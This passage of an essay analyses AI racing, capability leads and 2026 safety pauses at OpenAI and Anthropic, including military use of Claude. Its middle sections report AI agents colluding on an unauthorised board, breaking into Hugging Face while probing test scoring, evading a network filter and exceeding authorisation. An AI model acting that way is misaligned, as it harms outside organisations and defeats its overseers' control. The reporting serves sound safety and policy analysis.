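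The 10% group was added later, and it differed from the others in more than its risk level. About 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The differences between groups were no longer statistically significant after adjustment for nationality and other characteristics.

The prize structure helps explain why people chose Unsafe so often even at a maximum risk of 90%. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, the expected length of the race, each ends up with 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe once against an opponent who never does wins by half a step and can expect about 99 units, even after accounting for a 10% risk of losing everything. The whole prize goes to the player in front, however small the lead, and many people fear the same will be true in AI.

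The opponent's previous choice was the best predictor of a player's choice. In one of the main regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen Unsafe. If real developers behave like this, one careless developer can make others careless, and the time available then depends on more developers' dates.

The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048) when the analysis accounted for first-round choices, and not significant (*p* = 0.113) when it didn't. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were instead estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again.

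The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, which they acknowledge weakens the evidence. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas much of the harm from a misaligned system would fall on other people.

### The case for racing and the case against it

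Supporters of racing have a good argument against a duty for careful developers to slow down, even if rivalry makes everyone less safe. Suppose a careful company is six months ahead of a careless one. If the careful company stops work for six months, the careless company still builds its system on the same date, so the time available for alignment does not grow. The careful company also loses months it could have spent testing its system or using it to help with alignment research.

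People make a similar argument about countries. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* sums it up as the claim that if we don't build it, they will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind it:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it alone will be able to dominate everyone else.
- A country's security depends on who that is.
- Some other country is racing, or probably will.

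Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in an influential 2024 forecast that in the AI race "the free world's very survival will be at stake."

Another argument for racing is that researchers may need very capable systems to learn how to align them, and that such systems may do some of the research. If so, slowing AI down would slow alignment research too, and the extra months would help little.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that the relevant time is how long researchers have at each level of capability. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and work with each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it. Racing also draws people and computing power away from safety work. Tests for dangerous behaviour are much less useful if competition keeps a developer from stopping when it finds a problem. Some of the necessary work is also political, and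 legislatures and international negotiations do not speed up just because AI development does.

They also doubt that the winner would dominate. A small lead may not be enough, and a large one is hard to keep because rivals can steal a model or train their own on its outputs. A country that expects to lose might sabotage the leader's data centres.

They use a payoff table to show what these points change. Each number below is the value to one country of one combination of choices, and they ask readers to trust only the order of the numbers.

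| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4, which they reduce to 3 | 2, which they reduce to 1 |

With the original numbers, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better for each whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. With the reduced numbers, racing is still better if the rival races and equally good if it doesn't, so holding back is never the better choice.

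To complete the argument, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival is certain to race if the country does, and races with probability *q* if the country holds back. Holding back is then worth 3(1 − *q*), which is better than racing if *q* is below one third with the original numbers, or below two thirds with the reduced ones. Even someone who accepts the racers' own payoffs should therefore hold back if the rival is likely enough to do the same in return.

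Whether racing is worthwhile also depends on how dangerous the technology is. If mutual restraint is worth 3, and winning alone is worth 4 when all goes well and 0 after a disaster, then winning alone is better only if the chance of disaster is below 25%. The limit is lower for anyone who considers extinction worse than losing the race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that countries were not yet truly racing, because governments had invested relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models had open weights. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. This greatly limits how far their argument applies to companies, since a frontier company can hardly doubt that its competitors are trying to get ahead. Still, UChicago Harris reports that in the model Dziuda and her co-authors studied,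 a firm that credibly commits to a slower approach leads its competitors to slow down as well.

The case for a careful company racing also depends on the company lengthening its lead over its rivals and then using that lead for safety work. If it develops advanced AI six months sooner and its competitors copy enough to do the same, its lead is unchanged and everyone has six months less to work on alignment.

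### How large the leads are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a one-point gain takes a little under four weeks.

The table below applies that rate to scores from spring 2026. It shows the best-scoring model from each of four American companies and from Moonshot, a Chinese company whose model has open weights.

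| Company and model | Release in 2026 | Score | Months behind the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 159.4 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 156.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 156.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | April | 155.1 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 | April | 151.6 | 6.6 |

The American companies' scores are too close for their order to mean much. Epoch AI gives a plausible range of 155.8 to 167.5 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 153.1 to 164.1 for Claude Opus 4.7, so the two overlap heavily. The leader also changes quickly. When Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, it scored higher than OpenAI's best model, but OpenAI passed it two weeks later with GPT-5.4 Pro.

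Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. This seems to conflict with Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), the index describes the gap as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March.

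The two findings use different measures, and a small percentage difference in scores can correspond to a long time between releases. GPT-5.5 scores only about 5% higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's index, yet OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. The lag in months is the more useful figure for judging how much time is available for alignment.

Even that figure depends on how one measures it. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. Part of the difficulty, scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, is that companies release models in jumps, so a trailing model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. Comparing it with the next leader up, the next one down, or a smooth line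 through all of them gives different answers.

Luck can distort the comparison as well. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a given score has often been a little lucky on the test. If testers run more closed models than open ones, this luck makes closed models look further ahead than they are.

The lag also varies by skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, which bear more directly on how dangerous a system is than general test scores do. The lag was about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

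All of these figures are for models that companies have let outsiders test. Based on them, a careful leader is probably a few months ahead of its nearest competitor, and perhaps half a year ahead of Chinese and open-weight developers. Nobody knows how long it would take to find an alignment method that works on systems more capable than people, but a few months would be very little time.

### What a delay buys

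At 14 points a year, a six-week delay holds the frontier back by about 1.6 points on Epoch's index, and a six-month delay by 7. The index rises in a roughly straight line, so it has no fixed doubling time, but other measures of capability do, such as the length of the tasks an AI system can complete. For these, dividing the delay by the doubling time gives the number of doublings postponed. The table gives the results for three assumed doubling times, with the growth each delay postpones in brackets.

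| Assumed doubling time | Six-week delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.46 doublings (×1.4) | 2 doublings (×4) |
| 4 months | 0.35 doublings (×1.3) | 1.5 doublings (×2.8) |
| 7 months | 0.20 doublings (×1.1) | 0.86 doublings (×1.8) |

If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, for example, and the best system can complete ten-hour tasks, a six-week delay postpones an advance to tasks of nearly 13 hours. A six-month delay postpones an advance to about 28 hours. The faster AI improves, the more progress each month of delay postpones, but work that moves at human speed, such as writing laws, still gains only one month.

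These figures assume that every frontier developer waits. A delay by one company moves the earliest date by no more than its lead over the next developer that would go ahead. On the spring 2026 scores, OpenAI led Google DeepMind by 2.3 months. With that lead, a six-week delay by the leader alone moves the date by the full six weeks, but a six-month delay moves it by only 2.3 months. A six-month delay by all the American companies would move the date by the full six months if Chinese developers were seven months behind, but by only four months if they were four months behind, the smallest gap that Epoch AI recorded.

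This calculation could be too pessimistic, because it assumes followers advance at the same pace whatever the leader does. Developers who train on a leading model's outputs have less to copy when the leader stops, so the leader might keep some of its lead through the delay. The calculation could also be too optimistic if a rival saw the delay as its chance to win and sped up.

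## How companies' decisions to train, use and release AI change the time available

A developer changes its own timeline by deciding how much computing power to buy, when to start pre-training a model, how to use the model internally, when to release it, and whether to publish its weights. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back on some of these steps for safety reasons while other developers kept going. Their pauses are some of the clearest examples of a leading company slowing down on its own.

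### Buying computing power

Developers often commit to computing power years before they use it. Anthropic disclosed its commitments on October 26, 2026, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus for selling its shares. Since late 2025 it has promised to spend at least $417 billion renting chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic owes the money even if business goes badly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total at about $800 billion, probably because he includes contracts that Anthropic can still cancel or has only planned.

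More computing power lets a developer train larger models and run more experiments, so the developer reaches AGI earlier. Developers may use some of that power for safety research, but in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always made AGI arrive sooner.

Long computing contracts also make it expensive to delay training. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI, which develops the competing Grok models, up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Once SpaceXAI supplies all the promised capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, the rent will be about $3.1 billion a month, or $4.3 billion for six weeks. Anthropic owes this rent even if it postpones a training run, which gives it a reason to train. It wouldn't lose the whole sum by waiting,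 because it can use the chips for customers or safety research.

SpaceXAI can't train Grok on the chips it rents to Anthropic, but it can use the rent to pay for more chips. If Anthropic had rented less, a rival might have taken some of the remaining capacity, since Yeni Şafak reports that Google and Meta were both looking for new funding for data centres.

### Starting pre-training

Everything else that a company does with a model comes after pre-training, so a later start tends to delay every later step.

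Anthropic once had a general rule, set out in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, that it would hold back more capable models until it had stronger safeguards. Other leading companies published similar policies. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an early retreat. In the 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of safeguards by the time it had a model that needed the third. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards, without having published everything it had promised about the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was out of date and that its current policy did say which capabilities would require the fourth level.

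In a larger change, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change came with version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

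The new rule has some logic, because a company that is level with its rivals can't postpone the first dangerous system by stopping alone. But its own system could also go wrong. In the earlier example of five developers who each have a 90% chance of applying alignment properly, the chance of at least one failure is 41%. If one of the five stops, the chance falls to 34%, even if that company had no lead. Also, if every company adopts the rule when leads are only a few months, each can decide that its own lead is too small to justify a pause, in which case nobody pauses.

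On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pre-training of the company's next frontier model would start in January 2027 instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Amodei wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

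Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from training and running frontier models to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others were following, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The staff transfers could matter more than the delay because they take people away from making models more capable and may shorten the time needed to find a better alignment method.

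UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and that Amodei expected it to make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it. The next model may therefore arrive less than six weeks later than it otherwise would have.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the disclosure attributed the delay to protecting the weights from theft.

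### Using a model inside the company

A model can do damage before its developer releases it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They used stolen passwords or keys and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its system was responsible.

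METR, which evaluates frontier models, examined the agents' behaviour in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

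Nobody at OpenAI had asked for this attack, so it was a failure of alignment as defined here. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) notes that it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that is just as misaligned but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet by hijacking large numbers of computers.

Delaying a public release does nothing about this kind of accident, because the agents were still inside the company. The relevant decisions are how to train and test a model and what to let it do before release. OpenAI changed several of these:

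- On August 7, it paused internal work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).
- On August 18, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The pause applied to training that prepared its latest models for deployment.
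- It held back its largest planned run of this kind until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI then began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on September 3, less than a week after restarting the large run.

A broader pause followed in late September, when OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. "Inference with tool-use" means running a model that can operate other software, so the pause covered much of the models' internal use as well as their training. Accounts of the cause differ. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), connects the pause to incidents over the summer. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes it to an agent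 that got past a network filter on September 20 and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced on July 30 that Claude had broken into three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company then stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) describes this as a pause in training unreleased models, but Axios' account suggests that it covered only part of the training. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by September 1.

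Pausing tests also has a drawback for safety, because a developer learns less about a model it isn't testing. Anthropic was probably right to stop tests that had let Claude reach real organisations, but the weeks-long pause had this drawback for alignment too.

### Using a model to build its successor

A company's internal use of AI also affects how quickly its next model arrives. METR worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and, according to Tech Trenches' summary, estimated that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI, mostly with AI assisting researchers rather than working alone. This is an outside estimate, but METR found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the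 evidence that METR considered most informative.

In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments and does not commit to them permanently.

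Researchers can keep using the previous model during the 14-day wait, so progress is delayed by much less than 14 days. Suppose the old model lets them work twice as fast as they could without AI, and the new one would let them work 2.5 times as fast. In 14 days with the old model, they do the equivalent of 28 days of unaided work instead of 35. Once they have the new model, they need 2.8 days to make up the missing seven days of work.

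More generally, if researchers work at speed *r*₁ with the old model and *r*₂ with the new one, a wait of *W* days sets them back by

*W* × (1 − *r*₁/*r*₂)

At the same two speeds, the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require would delay them by 12 to 18 days. These speeds are invented, and the calculation leaves out any further acceleration from models that the new one helps to build. But it does show that a 14-day wait adds little time unless the new model is far more useful than the old one.

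The two-week wait might be more useful for finding faults. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that models could pass on to their successors flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Testing during the wait could catch some of them before the model helps to build another. But Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and Tech Trenches notes that Amodei does not say anyone checks the 14 days.

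### Releasing a model to the public

Releasing a model shortens the time available mainly by speeding up other developers. They can study what the model does and train their own models on its outputs, and they feel pressure to release their own in response. Sales also help the company pay for its next model. But release also lets outside researchers find faults and shows the public and legislators what AI can do.

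Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. In April it called Mythos too dangerous for the public, but an unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. But a company that withholds a model from customers while using it in its own research can lose sales and still reach the next level of capability just as soon.

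Companies delayed releases in late 2026 for different reasons. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, programs that detect when someone is asking a model for dangerous help, were not good enough. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

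The limit on staff use is more directly relevant to alignment than the better classifiers are. A classifier can stop a customer from getting help with an attack, but it doesn't change what the model tries to do.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October had more to do with alignment. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). KTVU adds that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns. Withholding the model from customers prevented it from going beyond its instructions in thousands of other companies' systems. How much the decision delayed more capable models depends on whether OpenAI kept using GPT-6.1 Astra to develop them.

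### Publishing the weights

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible and lets other developers skip pre-training, the stage that Anthropic postponed. Suppose a careless developer needs 12 months to pre-train a model and six more to turn it into a dangerous system. If another company publishes the weights of a good enough model, the developer needs only six months instead of 18.

Open models also compete for customers. The Chinese company Moonshot offers Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Yeni Şafak. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, though Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money customers spent there. Cheap open models could slow the leading companies by reducing their income, or push them to release better models sooner. Anthropic seems to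 be under pressure from this competition, since it cut its Claude Opus prices by 20% in September.

Publishing a model's weights can also help alignment research. Huang and colleagues measured how much capability models lose through safety training, using models that anyone can download. They could not have trained a closed model in the same way. But the models they used were much less capable than frontier models, so developers could support much of this research by publishing older models and keeping the newest ones closed.

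Stealing a model would speed up a rival about as much as if the model had been published. A rival that stole a finished Claude model would skip pre-training and might not adopt Anthropic's precautions. If Anthropic's six-week delay improves its security enough to prevent a theft, the delay could lengthen the time available, even if waiting six weeks would not do so by itself.

### What rivals did during the pauses

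Other work and other companies carried on during every pause.

| Period in 2026 | What companies held back | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| July to early September | Some reinforcement learning at Anthropic and OpenAI | OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September | OpenAI's training and tool use for its most capable models; the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 |
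| October to December | Anthropic's next pre-training run and the general release of some new models | Google's releases of four Gemini 4 models; Anthropic's releases of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9 |

Google made its last release in this period, Gemini 4 Neon, on November 18, even though Anthropic had already disclosed its delay. Google says the model ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

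Public evidence doesn't establish that Google sped up because Anthropic slowed down. Neon was released 23 days after the prospectus, and training a frontier model can take months, so Google had almost certainly begun training Neon before it could have read about the delay. Google might have moved the launch date, but nothing public shows that it did. A better test would be whether Google changed the start of its next pre-training run, but outsiders can't see that.

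Neon is relevant to whether Anthropic had a lead to give up. If Google had already caught up, Anthropic's delay did nothing to postpone the first dangerous system. But a coding ranking measures only part of a model's ability, and neither company's released models show what it has in-house. Amodei says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which is why he calls six weeks substantial.

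The August pauses are more likely to have gained time for the whole industry, because OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training around the same time. However, the pauses were partial, and each company was mainly dealing with its own agents. Even if both had stopped completely for the two weeks OpenAI announced, and no other developer had been close, the industry would have gained two weeks. Amodei wrote in his September essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment, and a six-week delay is between a ninth and a seventeenth of that.

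A company that pauses can also lead others to follow its example. Amodei describes his "Race to the Top" strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When new employees join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice, he says, and customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

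Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws other companies into racing on capability as well as on safety. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low. He also cites Amodei's admission that a company can influence its rivals from second place. If so, Anthropic could accept a smaller lead and still have some influence.

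OpenAI's response on November 30 is weak support for Amodei. A few hours after his announcement, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. They wrote that the company would give up superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) rather than lose control of it. But Tech Trenches notes that they gave no numerical threshold or timetable. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said that Google was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI building better AI, which Amodei wants to slow.

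A company's delay is more likely to persuade rivals to follow if they can verify it. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators, including METR, access similar to an employee's. These evaluators might be able to confirm a future delay, which would partly address the complaint that Anthropic's schedule is private.

### Pressure from investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion. In its prospectus, the company warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious rivals, and that progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

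The same document shows why slowing down could cost Anthropic money. More than 80% of its revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. That figure overstates the danger of a short delay, because many customers would keep using an older Claude model if Anthropic offered nothing newer. They would have less reason to stay if Google released a newer model. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. On that reading, Amodei's proposal to slow this process conflicts with what his company has told its investors.

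Critics suspect a commercial motive for the calls to slow down as well. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that the proposal came from the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's earlier call for developers to slow down, on June 4, came only days after a confidential filing for the share sale. Tech Trenches lists more such coincidences but concedes that it can't prove anyone planned them. In a year with so many launches and financial announcements, some would happen by chance.

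The November delay did not clearly lower Anthropic's share price. The shares had fallen below their $83 sale price the week before, but rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Investors had also known about the delay for more than a month, and it would not affect sales until the new model was due.

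Anthropic could also afford to wait. It held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and the share sale added much more. Its founders will keep control indefinitely through a special class of share, according to Mowshowitz, so outside shareholders can't easily force the company to move faster. But they can sell their shares, which would lower the value of employees' shares and make it harder for Anthropic to raise money. That pressure would probably grow during a longer delay if customers began leaving for a rival's newer model.

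## How military demand and military policy change the time available

Armed forces can change the time available in three roles. As buyers, they pay for companies' models and set conditions on the sale. As developers, they could train powerful systems of their own. As rivals, they can frighten other governments into pushing for faster progress, regardless of what they have built. In 2026, the US armed forces were mainly buyers.

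### What the US military buys

In December 2025, the US Department of Defense launched GenAI.mil, a portal meant to give more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI models. Google's Gemini was the first model available. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok were added on August 31, 2026. The department expects staff to use ChatGPT for unclassified work such as logistics and administration, where the usual danger is an ordinary mistake in a document.

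Military leaders also describe themselves as buyers. The secretary of the Air Force, Troy Meink, wrote that its focus was "not on developing AI for its own sake" but on quickly delivering tools for combat, according to U.S. Space Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 begins with experiments using leading American models. Companies also adapt models for the Pentagon. Anthropic, for example, makes Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users.

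The strategy also orders a large expansion of computing power, from data centres to equipment near the battlefield, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Some of this computing power could one day train models, but running models for 3 million people also takes a lot of it. There is no good public evidence that the US military pre-trains frontier models itself. A secret project is possible, but it would need the scarce chips and researchers that companies are also competing for.

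The military's money probably does little to speed up the leading companies. In July 2025, the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That is at most $100 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026. It would pay for roughly one day of the computing capacity Anthropic rents from SpaceXAI. Larger contracts, or sales to the many companies that work for the military, could change this.

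### Claude in the Iran war

During the US war with Iran in 2026, US Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps commanders direct operations. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the system produced and ranked about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. US forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days, about 340 a day. These totals don't show how many strikes depended on Claude's suggestions, or how long people spent checking each one.

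Kane and Chaudhry worry that officers will trust a model too much when it gives them well-written recommendations with precise coordinates. They cite a test called HalluLens, on which frontier models made up answers to roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions. These results show that a fluent answer can be wrong, but they are weak evidence of Maven's error rate, because choosing targets from military intelligence is a different task from answering trivia.

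A strike on the wrong place could result from an error, from misuse or from misalignment, and each has different remedies.

| What happens | Type of failure | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives the wrong coordinates for a missile site | Battlefield error | Better data, more testing, more time for people to check |
| An officer asks for a list of civilian buildings to attack, and the model provides it accurately | Misuse | Military law, discipline, limits on how the military may use the model |
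| The model changes the target list to serve an aim that nobody gave it | Misalignment | Alignment research and better ways to check a model's aims |

There is no public evidence that Claude behaved in a misaligned way in Maven. But military use can shorten the time available even if nothing goes wrong and no company develops AI faster. How capable a misaligned system must be to cause a catastrophe depends partly on what people let it control. A misaligned model that controls missiles could do great damage without first breaking into other systems, which a model that fills in travel forms would have to do.

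Suppose that a system with control over weapons becomes dangerous at a score 7 points lower on Epoch AI's index than a system without it. At 14 points a year, developers would reach a dangerous score six months sooner. The 7-point figure is invented, but the reasoning suggests that keeping people in control of weapons leaves more time for alignment, provided those people have long enough to disagree with the system.

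### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Control over weapons was one of two issues that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage limits before Claude could be added to GenAI.mil. Anthropic had already allowed national security users to do things that ordinary customers may not, including offensive cyber operations. It agreed to drop most of the remaining limits, but refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

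On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without its usage limits.

Anthropic refused publicly. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". But he called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and wrote that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not rule out such weapons forever, and he had offered to help make the systems more reliable.

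Hegseth replied that the department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was still making the same complaint in November. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him saying of Anthropic in a television interview that "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do".

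Michael gave weapons development and battlefield management as examples of what Anthropic forbids. Those examples go well beyond the two bans described in the court record, and they are hard to reconcile with Claude's role in Maven.

The Pentagon has a reasonable point about who should decide, because a company that can forbid particular uses has some power over military policy, and nobody elected its managers. But Anthropic had less power than Hegseth suggested. The limits for military users existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them with software or see what the military did with Claude.

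Mass surveillance is a danger of misuse, because the system would be doing what its operators wanted. Amodei argued against autonomous weapons mainly because of the risk of error, but banning them also protects somewhat against misalignment, since it keeps a person between the model and the weapon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its order that models like Claude can depart from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk is higher when they act with little supervision.

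### The supply chain risk case

On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3 under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts, one for each law.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California, finding that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. She doubted that officials really feared sabotage. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract, writing "I think we are very close here." The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose workings people can't inspect.

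Anthropic lost in Washington on September 25, when two of three judges on the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law covers the risk that a person may "manipulate" a product to stop it working. The majority decided that the person needs no bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law was about deliberate subversion and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms.

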